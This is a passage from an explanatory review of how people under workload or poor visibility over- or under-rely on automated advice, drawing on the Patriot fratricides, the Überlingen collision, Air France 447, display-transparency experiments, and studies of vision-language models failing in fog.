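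Patriot's software already counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the missing reply was not independent evidence for the label, although it seemed to confirm it. A fault in the Tornado's IFF, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show, misled both the software and the people checking it. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely, although the codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system.

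A wider view of the airspace could have given the crew independent evidence. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.

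The crew were short of time and evidence, but the Ministry of Defence does not describe them as busy with many other tasks. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) quotes a US general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mislabelled one sortie in 10,000 as a threat, it would have produced about four false threats alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its threat labels would have been wrong. Patriot's success against ballistic missiles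 also gave crews little idea how far to trust an "anti-radiation missile" label.

### A safeguard that failed

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a launch. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

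The safeguard in this second case depended on the officer knowing, and remembering under pressure, that an order to get ready would also be an order to fire. Nobody weighed a recommendation and accepted it.

The US Air Force then stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrives, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. The Army increased oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but did not lengthen training much. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software.

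The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the British recommendations.

### Two instructions for one aircraft

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen. Both carried TCAS, a system that exchanges data with nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one advises its crew to climb and the other advises its crew to descend.

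One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. A second controller had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was working at two adjacent screens and on two radio frequencies while also handling a delayed Airbus bound for another airport. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, and the backup was faulty. The controller tried seven times to phone the airport about the Airbus.

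The technical work had also disabled a visual alert that would have warned of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know this, and a disabled alert looks the same as one that has detected no conflict. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

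| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev crew start to descend. TCAS tells them to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advice to climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
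| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster, and the copilot points this out |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev crew had seen the Boeing's lights, and visibility was at least 10 kilometres. But at night and at high altitude, pilots can hardly judge another aircraft's height or distance by eye, and these two were closing at about 710 knots. The controller also misled the crew by telling them the Boeing was ahead to the right, when it was to the left. The instructor seems to have searched the wrong part of the sky.

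The BFU could not establish why the instructor rejected the TCAS advice. He may have trusted air traffic control more, or doubted that TCAS entitled him to disobey a controller. He may also not have known that the other crew would receive the opposite advice. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not told them to descend first.

The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the TCAS advice came, because the copilot had gone to the lavatory. Despite the heavy load, he followed the advice, which was correct, within about two seconds. But he missed a sign that the Tupolev's crew was not following theirs. The controller's order to the Tupolev was audible on the Boeing's radio, and the BFU thinks the captain was probably too absorbed in his own descent to grasp what it meant.

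### Whose instruction prevails

Either instruction alone could have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have kept the aircraft apart if TCAS had not also intervened. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. A rule of precedence prevents this because both crews know in advance which source to follow.

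In 2002, the rules were unclear. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice, but it also described lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but also said pilots must follow TCAS in a conflict unless they invoked emergency authority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the advice but left pilots free to use their best judgement. European guidance said plainly that TCAS should prevail over a controller, but it had no legal force for either airline.

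The Boeing pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator, though never with a controller giving the opposite instruction. The Tupolev pilots had no simulator practice with TCAS.

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller said, unless doing so was too dangerous. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, also gave TCAS precedence over everything except basics such as avoiding the ground. ICAO now agrees that TCAS prevails over controllers, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. The BFU also asked for a way to send TCAS advice to controllers automatically, so that controllers need not rely on a busy crew's radio call. It wanted at least two controllers on duty in Zurich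 at all times.

Pilots who always follow TCAS will also follow it when it is wrong, for example because another aircraft has transmitted a false altitude. Accepting that risk makes sense if such errors are rare, because pilots at night have little evidence for identifying them. A pilot who rejects the advice also disrupts a plan that the other crew is probably following.

After the Patriot accidents, the US military changed its rules in the opposite direction, giving people more authority over the machine. The two reforms are compatible because each favored the source with better information. TCAS had data from both aircraft that neither the pilots nor the controller could match in the time available. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had less information about the airspace than the wider command network did, so it made sense to require approval from outside the battery. But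 outside approval is useful only if it can arrive in time, which is why Hawley doubts that the rule works against ballistic missiles.

### Guidance after the airspeed failed

Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, in cloud and slight turbulence, when ice disrupted its airspeed measurements. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The table shows times since the autopilot disconnected.

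| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. The displayed speed drops from about 275 to 60 knots, a stall warning sounds briefly twice, and the flight-director bars vanish |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds, and soon afterwards asks the pilot flying to descend |
| 0:31 | The speed display on the left is correct again |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, but the pilot flying keeps pulling the nose up |
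| About 1:00 | All three speed displays agree |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. The measured speeds then become invalid and the stall warning stops |
| About 2:10 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the warning starts again |
| 4:23 | The recording ends as the aircraft reaches the sea. All 228 people on board die |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The stall warning was correct, and it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. When the pilot lowered the nose, the warning came back. Anyone relying on the warning could have concluded that pulling up was working and that lowering the nose was making things worse.

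The flight director is a pair of bars on the pilot's display that show how to move the controls to reach a chosen flight path. AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that the bars reappeared several times after vanishing. The flight data cannot confirm the headline's claim, because a pilot who pulls up when the bars indicate nose-up may be doing so for another reason. The AF447 pilot also made his first nose-up input within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, before the bars had vanished and returned, so their later commands could not have started the climb, though they may have encouraged him to continue it.

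The pilots may have dismissed the correct stall warning in the same minutes that one of them followed misleading guidance. AeroSafety World (2012) suggests they may not have responded because they thought the warning was false, or because they mistook the shaking of the aircraft for a sign that it was flying too fast. The two short warnings at the start, when the speed readings failed, could have made the later one easier to doubt. Pilots in the drone simulation were also slow to act on alerts they had reason to think were false, but they knew about the false alarms in advance.

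The speed displays on Air France Flight 447 were wrong for much less time than the emergency lasted. The left display recovered after 29 seconds, and for a while all three agreed. But the crew had no easy way to know that the readings were right again, and by then they had many other problems. The copilot who was not flying read out the system's failure messages in a disorganised way and repeatedly called the captain. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot asked for the unreliable airspeed procedure, although both had practised dealing with that problem in a simulator within the previous year. Neither had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

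Airbus and Air France already knew that the speed probes had shortcomings. AVweb reports that they had begun fitting new ones two days before the crash, and that the European regulator had earlier decided not to require the change. The BEA made 41 recommendations, including some on pilot training and equipment certification. Agarwal writes in Bangalore Aviation that in one, the BEA asked the regulator to require a review of the flight director, so that it would either switch off permanently in a stall or show appropriate commands.

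### What the investigations leave out

The Patriot crew accepted a wrong label, the Tupolev crew rejected correct advice, and the Air France pilots failed to act on a correct warning. People under pressure therefore don't always follow machines. But we can't use these accidents to estimate how often load leads people to accept wrong advice or fail to follow correct advice.

Investigators mostly study events that ended badly. When a crew follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice, usually nothing goes wrong and nobody investigates. Accident files would therefore be full of misuse and disuse even if crews handled almost all advice well. A fair test of load would compare similar crews at high and low load and count every piece of advice they received. For Patriot, that would include the times when crews saw a friendly aircraft labelled as a threat and held their fire. For Air France 447,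 it would include other crews who lost their airspeed readings to ice and recovered.

The two crews at Überlingen do not provide a controlled comparison. The Boeing captain had fewer people to help him and still followed TCAS, but he had also trained in a simulator and had no order from the controller to do the opposite. Any of these differences could explain why he complied and the Tupolev crew did not. The Tornado board found contributory causes ranging from the software's criteria to the planning of air routes, and could not measure how much the one-minute deadline contributed. In Kogler's live-fire experiment, by contrast, the researchers could vary the soldiers' view and the accuracy of their identification system separately.

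Knowing the outcome also makes the right decision look easier than it was. The Tornado crew would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, but waiting could have killed the Patriot crew if the label had been correct. After the F-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, since the officer had acted as his training and commanders had encouraged him to. The BFU was more careful about the Tupolev's instructor. It listed the descent against TCAS advice as an immediate cause of the collision, but found it understandable that he had thought his decision was correct.

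## Which designs keep dependence appropriate under these conditions?

The accident investigators mostly recommended changes to rules, staffing and training. Designers can also change the advice itself, or the other work an operator has to do while receiving it. A good remedy should lead people who are busy, or who can't see well, to accept more correct advice and reject more wrong advice. Making an aid more persuasive achieves only the first, because people will accept more of its wrong advice too. Researchers have tested most remedies on people with a single task and a clear display. Success in those tests is a reason to try a remedy in harder conditions, but it doesn't show that it will work there.

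### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments in which students choose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. A map shows how long each vehicle would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could spot it, along with conditions, such as rain or traffic, that change these figures. An aid called the Recommender adjusts the figures for these conditions and recommends a vehicle, but it sometimes overlooks a condition or miscalculates its effect. To make the aid more "transparent", the researchers show students which conditions it counted and how much it added or subtracted for each.

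In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students had up to 25 seconds for each of 200 missions. An automated aid, the Recommender, was right on 75 percent of them. Showing its working raised students' acceptance of correct recommendations from 86 to 91 percent and made their correct decisions about a second faster. But it barely changed their rejection of wrong recommendations, which rose from 72 to 73 percent. Over 100 missions, students who saw the working would therefore accept about four more correct recommendations but reject almost no additional wrong ones.

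The display contained the information needed to catch the errors. For example, if the Recommender had not accounted for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments that used this task and found the same pattern. Showing the aid's working made students faster, lowered their workload ratings and raised their trust. Students accepted correct advice more often but did not reject wrong advice more often, and they were more inclined to agree with the aid in general.

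Showing an aid's working may help most when the aid is less reliable. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people an aid that was either 65 or 90 percent reliable. When the aid displayed only its final totals, people made worse use of correct advice from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one. When it displayed its full working, that difference disappeared. However, the researchers counted an acceptance as correct only if the person also judged correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Some of what they call disuse may therefore have been people misjudging the information rather than rejecting the advice.

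Showing the full working did not help people catch the more reliable aid's rare errors. They rejected 65 percent of its wrong recommendations when they saw the full working and 67 percent when they saw only the totals. People who saw the full working of the less reliable aid rejected 76 percent of its wrong recommendations. The more reliable aid gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations, so its percentages are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that showing the working helps people catch errors by an aid they have learned to trust.

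### Why more information can save time

In the same 2023 experiment, people took an average of 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision when they saw the full working and 18 seconds when they saw only the totals. The working probably made them faster by sparing them a calculation. Suppose a vehicle's journey takes 40 minutes, a storm adds 14, and the aid wrongly adds 10. If the aid displays only its total of 50, a person has to find the 40 and the 14 on the map and add them to discover the error. If it displays "+10" beside a storm symbol, the person can compare that directly with the 14 on the map.

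The format matters too. The researchers used simple symbols and bar graphs, and suggest that the written explanations in some other experiments gave people more to process.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) included a group with no extra display. That group averaged 14.2 seconds, compared with 19.9 seconds for people who saw totals and 15.7 for those who saw the full working. Showing the full working therefore saved time compared with showing totals, which were hard to check, but did not save time compared with showing no extra display.

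People may also save time by checking less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. Those with the more transparent aid checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. A busy operator could still benefit, because the time saved can go to other tasks, but checking less doesn't help the operator catch wrong advice.

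In that experiment, participants checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice when a mistake would cost them more money, though they also reported a higher workload. In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues also varied the money at stake in a similar task and found no effect on accuracy. Marking some decisions as important may therefore not help even in calm conditions, and a busy operator may not have time for the extra checks.

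### Reasons when time is short or other tasks compete

Two experiments in the uncrewed-vehicle series put people under load. In one, the time-pressure experiment described earlier, more transparent advice did not make up for having only 12 seconds to decide. The 2024 results suggest that a 12-second limit would cut many decisions short, since correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average with a 25-second limit. Showing how the advice was reached saved only about one second.

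In the other experiment, students also had tasks that the aid did not help with. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) report that transparency did not make up for the accuracy lost to those tasks either. They found that in both experiments, transparency made students more inclined to agree with the aid and improved their acceptance of correct advice more than their rejection of wrong advice.

A US Army experiment, described in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), had a more encouraging result. Sixty people supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulation. Over three half-hour missions, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes, 6 of them wrong. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats, read messages from their commander and answered questions about the situation. One group saw only the recommendations, another also saw the reason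 for each one, and a third also saw how old the information behind each reason was.

People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when RoboLeader gave its reasons. The benefit weakened when it also gave the age of its information. Wright and colleagues think the added age made the advice ambiguous, since participants had no clear way to decide whether a four-hour-old report was still valid.

The reasons may have worked because participants already had something to compare them with. For example, if RoboLeader recommended a detour because of fog, a participant might remember a message from the commander that the fog had cleared. In the uncrewed-vehicle task, students had to compare a set of graphs with a map to find an error, which is probably harder for a busy person.

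The RoboLeader result has two limits. The simulation paused while participants considered a recommendation, so they had several tasks but no time pressure when deciding. When Wright and colleagues repeated the experiment with more information about the alternative route, RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how many wrong recommendations people accepted. The reasons may therefore matter most when people know little about the options.

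None of these experiments reduced what participants could see. The software's reasons might help less in fog, because operators need their own evidence to check them against. Software could give a shape's outline as its reason for marking it, but an operator who sees only a blur can't judge the outline. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which used pictures obscured by visual noise, a heatmap of what had influenced the AI did not improve people's use of its advice.

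### Information without a recommendation, or only on request

If recommendations discourage people from thinking, a designer could provide the analysis without a recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment with 142 students, who each chose vehicles for missions, half of which came with recommendations. The recommendations were right 82.5 percent of the time. Students chose the best vehicle on 89 percent of missions with recommendations and 85 percent without them. The extra information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation.

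Students judged the accuracy of the aid's information slightly better without a recommendation (94 percent) than with one (93 percent). The researchers take this as a sign of closer scrutiny. But the difference is less than one mission in a block of 60, which would be a small benefit in exchange for losing the recommendation.

In the helicopter experiment by Friesen and colleagues, pilots chose the best route more often when a display showed only which routes were safe than when it recommended one. This seems to contradict Gegoff's results, but Friesen's figures come only from situations that the software handled badly, while Gegoff's students received mostly correct advice. Withholding recommendations will prevent some errors when the software fails, but will also deprive users of useful advice the rest of the time.

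Another design lets operators ask for the working when they want it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025 in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. Students asked for the full working on 39 percent of missions in one experiment and 43 percent in the other, although it appeared immediately and without penalty. About a fifth of the students never asked for it. Students tended to ask when a mission looked difficult, but they used the advice no more accurately with this choice than with either fixed display.

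In the first of these experiments, students rated their workload higher if they had to decide when to ask for the extra information, though the second did not confirm this. The students had no other task. An operator with several tasks would have less time to judge when the information was worth asking for, so this remedy seems poorly suited to a heavy workload.

In their final block of missions, students who saw the full working behind the advice used the advice better than those who did not, but this was not true in the first block. Operators may need to become familiar with a detailed display in quiet conditions before it can help them in busy ones.

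### Showing how confident the aid is

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which pieces of advice are more doubtful than others. In Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the Recommender labeled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" for about half of the students. The researchers explained that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent, which matched how often the advice was right.

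Students used the labels, but the labels did not improve overall accuracy because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Students accepted 91 percent of correct advice labelled "highly confident" and 87 percent of correct advice labelled "somewhat confident". They rejected 64 percent of wrong advice labelled "highly confident" and 74 percent of wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident".

Even perfect use of the labels would have improved accuracy only slightly. Students chose correctly on about 83 percent of practice missions without the aid. If their errors were independent of the aid's, an ideal observer with the same ability using the aid would be right on about 86 percent of missions without the labels and 88 percent with them. For the drone operator at dusk, with a d' of 1, the same labels would raise accuracy from about 78 to 80 percent.

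The confidence labels could be more useful for deciding which recommendations to check. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an error loses 100 points and a check catches 80 percent of errors. Of 100 recommendations, 25 are wrong, including 5 of the 50 labeled high confidence and 20 of the 50 labeled lower confidence. Without labels, each check saves an average of 20 points. With labels, checking a high-confidence recommendation saves an average of 8 points, and checking a lower-confidence one saves 32.

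| Cost of a check | Errors caught without labels | Errors caught with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points (fairly busy) | 20 of 25, by checking everything | 16 of 25, by checking half |
| 25 points (very busy) | None, because no check is worth making | 16 of 25, by checking half |

With the labels, a fairly busy operator would catch slightly fewer errors but spend half as much time checking. A very busy operator would catch most errors instead of none. This supports a suggestion by Tatasciore and colleagues, which they did not test, that confidence information may help mainly when people have other tasks. They point out that Wiczorek and Manzey, who did find benefits, had participants do another task alongside the alarm task.

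Graded alarms, which have more than two levels, have had mixed results when workload is high. Such an alarm might indicate that a reading is "ok", "potentially too high" or "too high". People performed better with graded alarms in Wiczorek and Manzey's study, but in Wickens and Colcombe's traffic experiment, adding a "maybe" level did not reliably protect busy pilots.

People may also treat low confidence as a reason to do the opposite of what an aid advises. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which pilots got advice about ice building up on an aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence followed wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice. That was usually sensible because such advice was right only 25 percent of the time, but it would be a bad habit with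 an aid whose low-confidence advice was right 60 percent of the time.

A confidence display is only as reliable as the estimates it shows. If a drone's software does not lower its confidence when fog blurs the camera, the display will encourage the operator to accept more of the software's errors just as they become more common.

### Changing who does what as the load changes

A designer can reduce the operator's other work instead of improving the advice. Adaptive automation takes over tasks when workload gets too high and gives them back when it falls. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested two features of such a system with 24 US Army aviators, who did four tasks at once in ten-minute trials. The system estimated the aviators' workload from a model of how much the current combination of tasks should demand, rather than by measuring their mental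 state.

With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. With forced handover, the system made these changes without the aviator's approval, and the aviator could not overrule them. In half the trials, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and made aviators worse at multitasking and at monitoring lights that they had to turn off when they came on. They recommend voluntary handover, with the panel hidden by default. But the study's average scores do not fit the conclusion about the panel. The table below gives some of these scores, reversed where necessary so that higher is better for every measure except rated workload.

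| Condition | Multitasking | Light monitoring | Radio messages | Rated workload | Understanding the situation | Anticipating events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No panel, forced | 0.62 | 63.8 | 47.7 | 61.1 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| No panel, voluntary | 0.64 | 66.6 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Panel, forced | 0.76 | 67.6 | 40.8 | 62.2 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Panel, voluntary | 0.83 | 67.3 | 76.7 | 59.9 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

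With the panel, aviators were better at multitasking, monitoring the lights, and anticipating events. They understood the current situation slightly less well, and their workload ratings did not clearly change. The researchers based their main conclusion on a statistical method that combines many measures into a few scores. This method can reverse the direction of a measure, which may explain why the conclusion doesn't match these results. In any case, the results are not a good reason to hide the panel.

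The case for voluntary handover is stronger. Aviators handled radio messages better and scored higher on questions about the current situation when they handed tasks to the automation themselves. However, one of those questions asked which tasks the system had recently automated, which is easier to answer for someone who turned the automation on. Aviators also looked less at the automated fuel task when they had handed it over themselves. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, but the aviators' trust ratings did not differ significantly. Because the automation was imperfect, looking less could also have made them miss its errors.

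The experiment did not record how often aviators accepted good suggestions or rejected bad ones. It also had no condition without adaptive automation, so it can't show whether adaptive automation helped. The 1992 Navy experiment gives some evidence that it can, since people monitored gauges faster while software did another task. However, they paid limited attention to the automated task. Adaptive automation can therefore free attention for checking one source of advice while reducing checks on another. It makes most sense for tasks where an unnoticed error would do little harm.

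### Practising with failures

Operators who have rarely seen an aid fail may not expect it to, so trainers could include failures in practice sessions. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people handling several tasks caught far more of the automation's failures when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant. When reliability was constant, a higher failure rate made no clear difference. If the same holds for training, trainers should vary the aid's reliability instead of just adding failures.

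This evidence is indirect because those participants experienced the changes during the task, not in training beforehand. The effect of a training session might also fade after months of working with an aid that almost never fails.

Training could also make people too suspicious. Busy pilots in the drone simulation who knew to expect false alarms often responded too late to real failures. Operators therefore need to practise accepting correct advice as well as rejecting wrong advice, under the time limits of the real job and while doing its other tasks. The Air France pilots had both recently practised dealing with unreliable airspeed, but neither asked for the procedure when they needed it.

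### Giving the advice later

Someone who sees an aid's answer first may never form an independent judgment. Asking for the person's own answer before showing the advice can prevent this and usually reduces overreliance, but it protects less well when the person can't see clearly. In the face-matching experiment and the one with obscured pictures, people always answered first, but they still gave up many right answers when the advice was wrong.

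Delaying advice can also make people reject correct advice more often. After committing to an answer, people in the face-matching experiment kept it more than half the time when the system disagreed, although they would have done better to defer almost every time.

Having operators answer before they see the advice also takes time, which they may not have when they are busy. Thirty-six seconds before the collision over Überlingen, TCAS advised the Boeing crew to descend. Asking the captain for an opinion first would have used up some of those seconds. The slow AI in the drone-marker experiments misled people less, but possibly only because some of its verdicts came too late.

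Asking people to answer first therefore suits decisions where they can see the evidence well and have time to reconsider, such as reviewing recorded drone footage after a flight. A pilot flying through dust or an operator with several alarms sounding has neither advantage. They would benefit more from a second sensor, a quick way to check the advice, or fewer other tasks.

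## Do the findings carry over to today's AI advisers?

Most of the aids in these experiments did one narrow job, often with an error rate that researchers had fixed in advance. A current AI model can describe a camera picture, answer questions about it and give reasons for its answers. The findings about limited attention should still hold, because a more capable adviser doesn't give a busy operator more time or a clearer view. It is less certain that the findings about how people learn when to doubt an aid will carry over, because AI models' mistakes are harder to anticipate.

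### Open-ended questions and fluent answers

A drone operator who asks an AI model about a dark shape still has to decide whether zooming in is worth the time. Checking may take longer than with a simple marker, because the operator may also have several sentences to read.

A marker is either right or wrong, but many questions people ask AI models have no single right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that the goal of well-calibrated trust assumes there is one. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The hiker accepted correct advice, so this was not misuse in the usual sense, but length may have been the wrong basis for the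 choice. Experiments that measure how often people follow wrong advice are therefore most informative about questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a shape is a vehicle.

AI models also tend to give advice in fluent, confident language. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested the idea directly.

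### Mistakes that are hard to anticipate

People can learn when to distrust an aid if its errors follow a pattern they can recognise. The collision-avoidance adviser Caskade, for example, erred mostly on problems that were also hard for people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong.

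The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. But the questions came in groups of four close variants. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the top five's average score fell to about 86 percent. When one of the better models failed a group, it typically answered three variants correctly every time and failed only the other one. An operator who saw a model count one set of vehicles correctly would therefore have limited reason to trust its next count.

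Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. That share is high partly because 58 percent of the test questions included a picture. An AI model classified the causes of the errors, though a second one produced nearly the same share (72 percent). More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When the researchers lowered the reasoning effort of one Google model, its reliability score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 on vision tasks.

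People and models also tended to do badly on different types of question. Across 19 types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were most accurate on vision questions, where the models were least accurate. A person should therefore be a useful check on a model's reading of a picture, because the person will often see what the model got wrong. But fog or a heavy workload could remove that advantage, because it depends on having a clear view and time to look.

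A second AI model may be a weaker check than it appears, because different models often failed on the same question. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

### When fog affects the model too

Several studies have measured how models respond when the images they are given get worse. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small open models to identify an object marked with a red box. The models chose from four options, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. In a separate test, they could also choose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide".

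| Model | Right, clear picture | Right, 7.8 m visibility | Average stated confidence, 7.8 m | Chose "cannot tell", 7.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99% | 38% | 90% | 85% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98% | 31% | 92% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96% | 36% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99% | 41% | 72% | 95% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 85% | 28% | None given | 100% |

Accuracy declined little until visibility dropped below about 60 metres, then fell sharply. Most of the models remained confident at much lower visibility, but chose "cannot tell" when they had the option. SmolVLM2 also chose it for 96 percent of the clear pictures, so its result means little. The wording of the option mattered for some models. When it was "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B chose it only 53 percent of the time at 7.8 metres.

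The models behaved more dangerously when Fauzan and Surya asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the object in the box was a car. In the thickest fog, the models they examined answered "no" almost every time and with high confidence, even when the true answer was "yes". Models that had earlier used "cannot tell" sensibly now hardly ever chose it. If a drone's software worked this way, it would show no markers in fog and give no warning that fog was blocking the camera's view. An operator who assumed that no markers meant an empty road would be relying on them when they gave no information about the road.

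These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the fog was simulated. The leading models may fail at a different level of visibility, but vision is a weakness for them too. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best score for recognising text in images was 45.3 percent.

Operators can't reliably tell by looking at a picture whether a model will misread it. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine open models on pictures altered in 49 ways. Heavy darkening reduced accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average, but a mild frosted-glass blur reduced it by 8.1. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a much larger effect of darkness. In its most severe low-light condition, one model's accuracy fell from 99 to 22 percent and another's from 97 to 42 percent.

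The two studies probably disagree partly because "severe" darkness was not the same in both. Fauzan and Surya found a similar problem with a standard set of five fog levels. They estimated that even the thickest level matched a visibility of about 55 metres, and their models still did nearly as well at that visibility as on clear pictures. A model that does well on the standard set could therefore still fail in real fog.

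Larger models can also remain too confident. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 fell from 96.5 to 70.5 percent as researchers corrupted more of its inputs, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7 to 98.5 percent. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), four models gave 17 percent of their wrong answers with high confidence when their inputs were clean, and 32 percent when text, video and audio were all corrupted. Showing the operator the model's confidence would not have protected them in either case.

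Problems with different inputs can also make each other worse. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four open models on questions they answered using a picture and retrieved documents. They were right 92 to 94 percent of the time with clean inputs and 41 to 60 percent with degraded ones. Blurring the picture and adding misleading documents together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, a drone's AI that also reads old intelligence reports might be most easily misled by them when it can't see the road.

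Advice from a model that sees the same poor picture as the person deserves less weight, but people may not make this adjustment. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, but they also ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own, and so counted some evidence twice. Because the second mistake increases reliance on the AI, training that corrected only the first could lead radiologists to rely on it too heavily.

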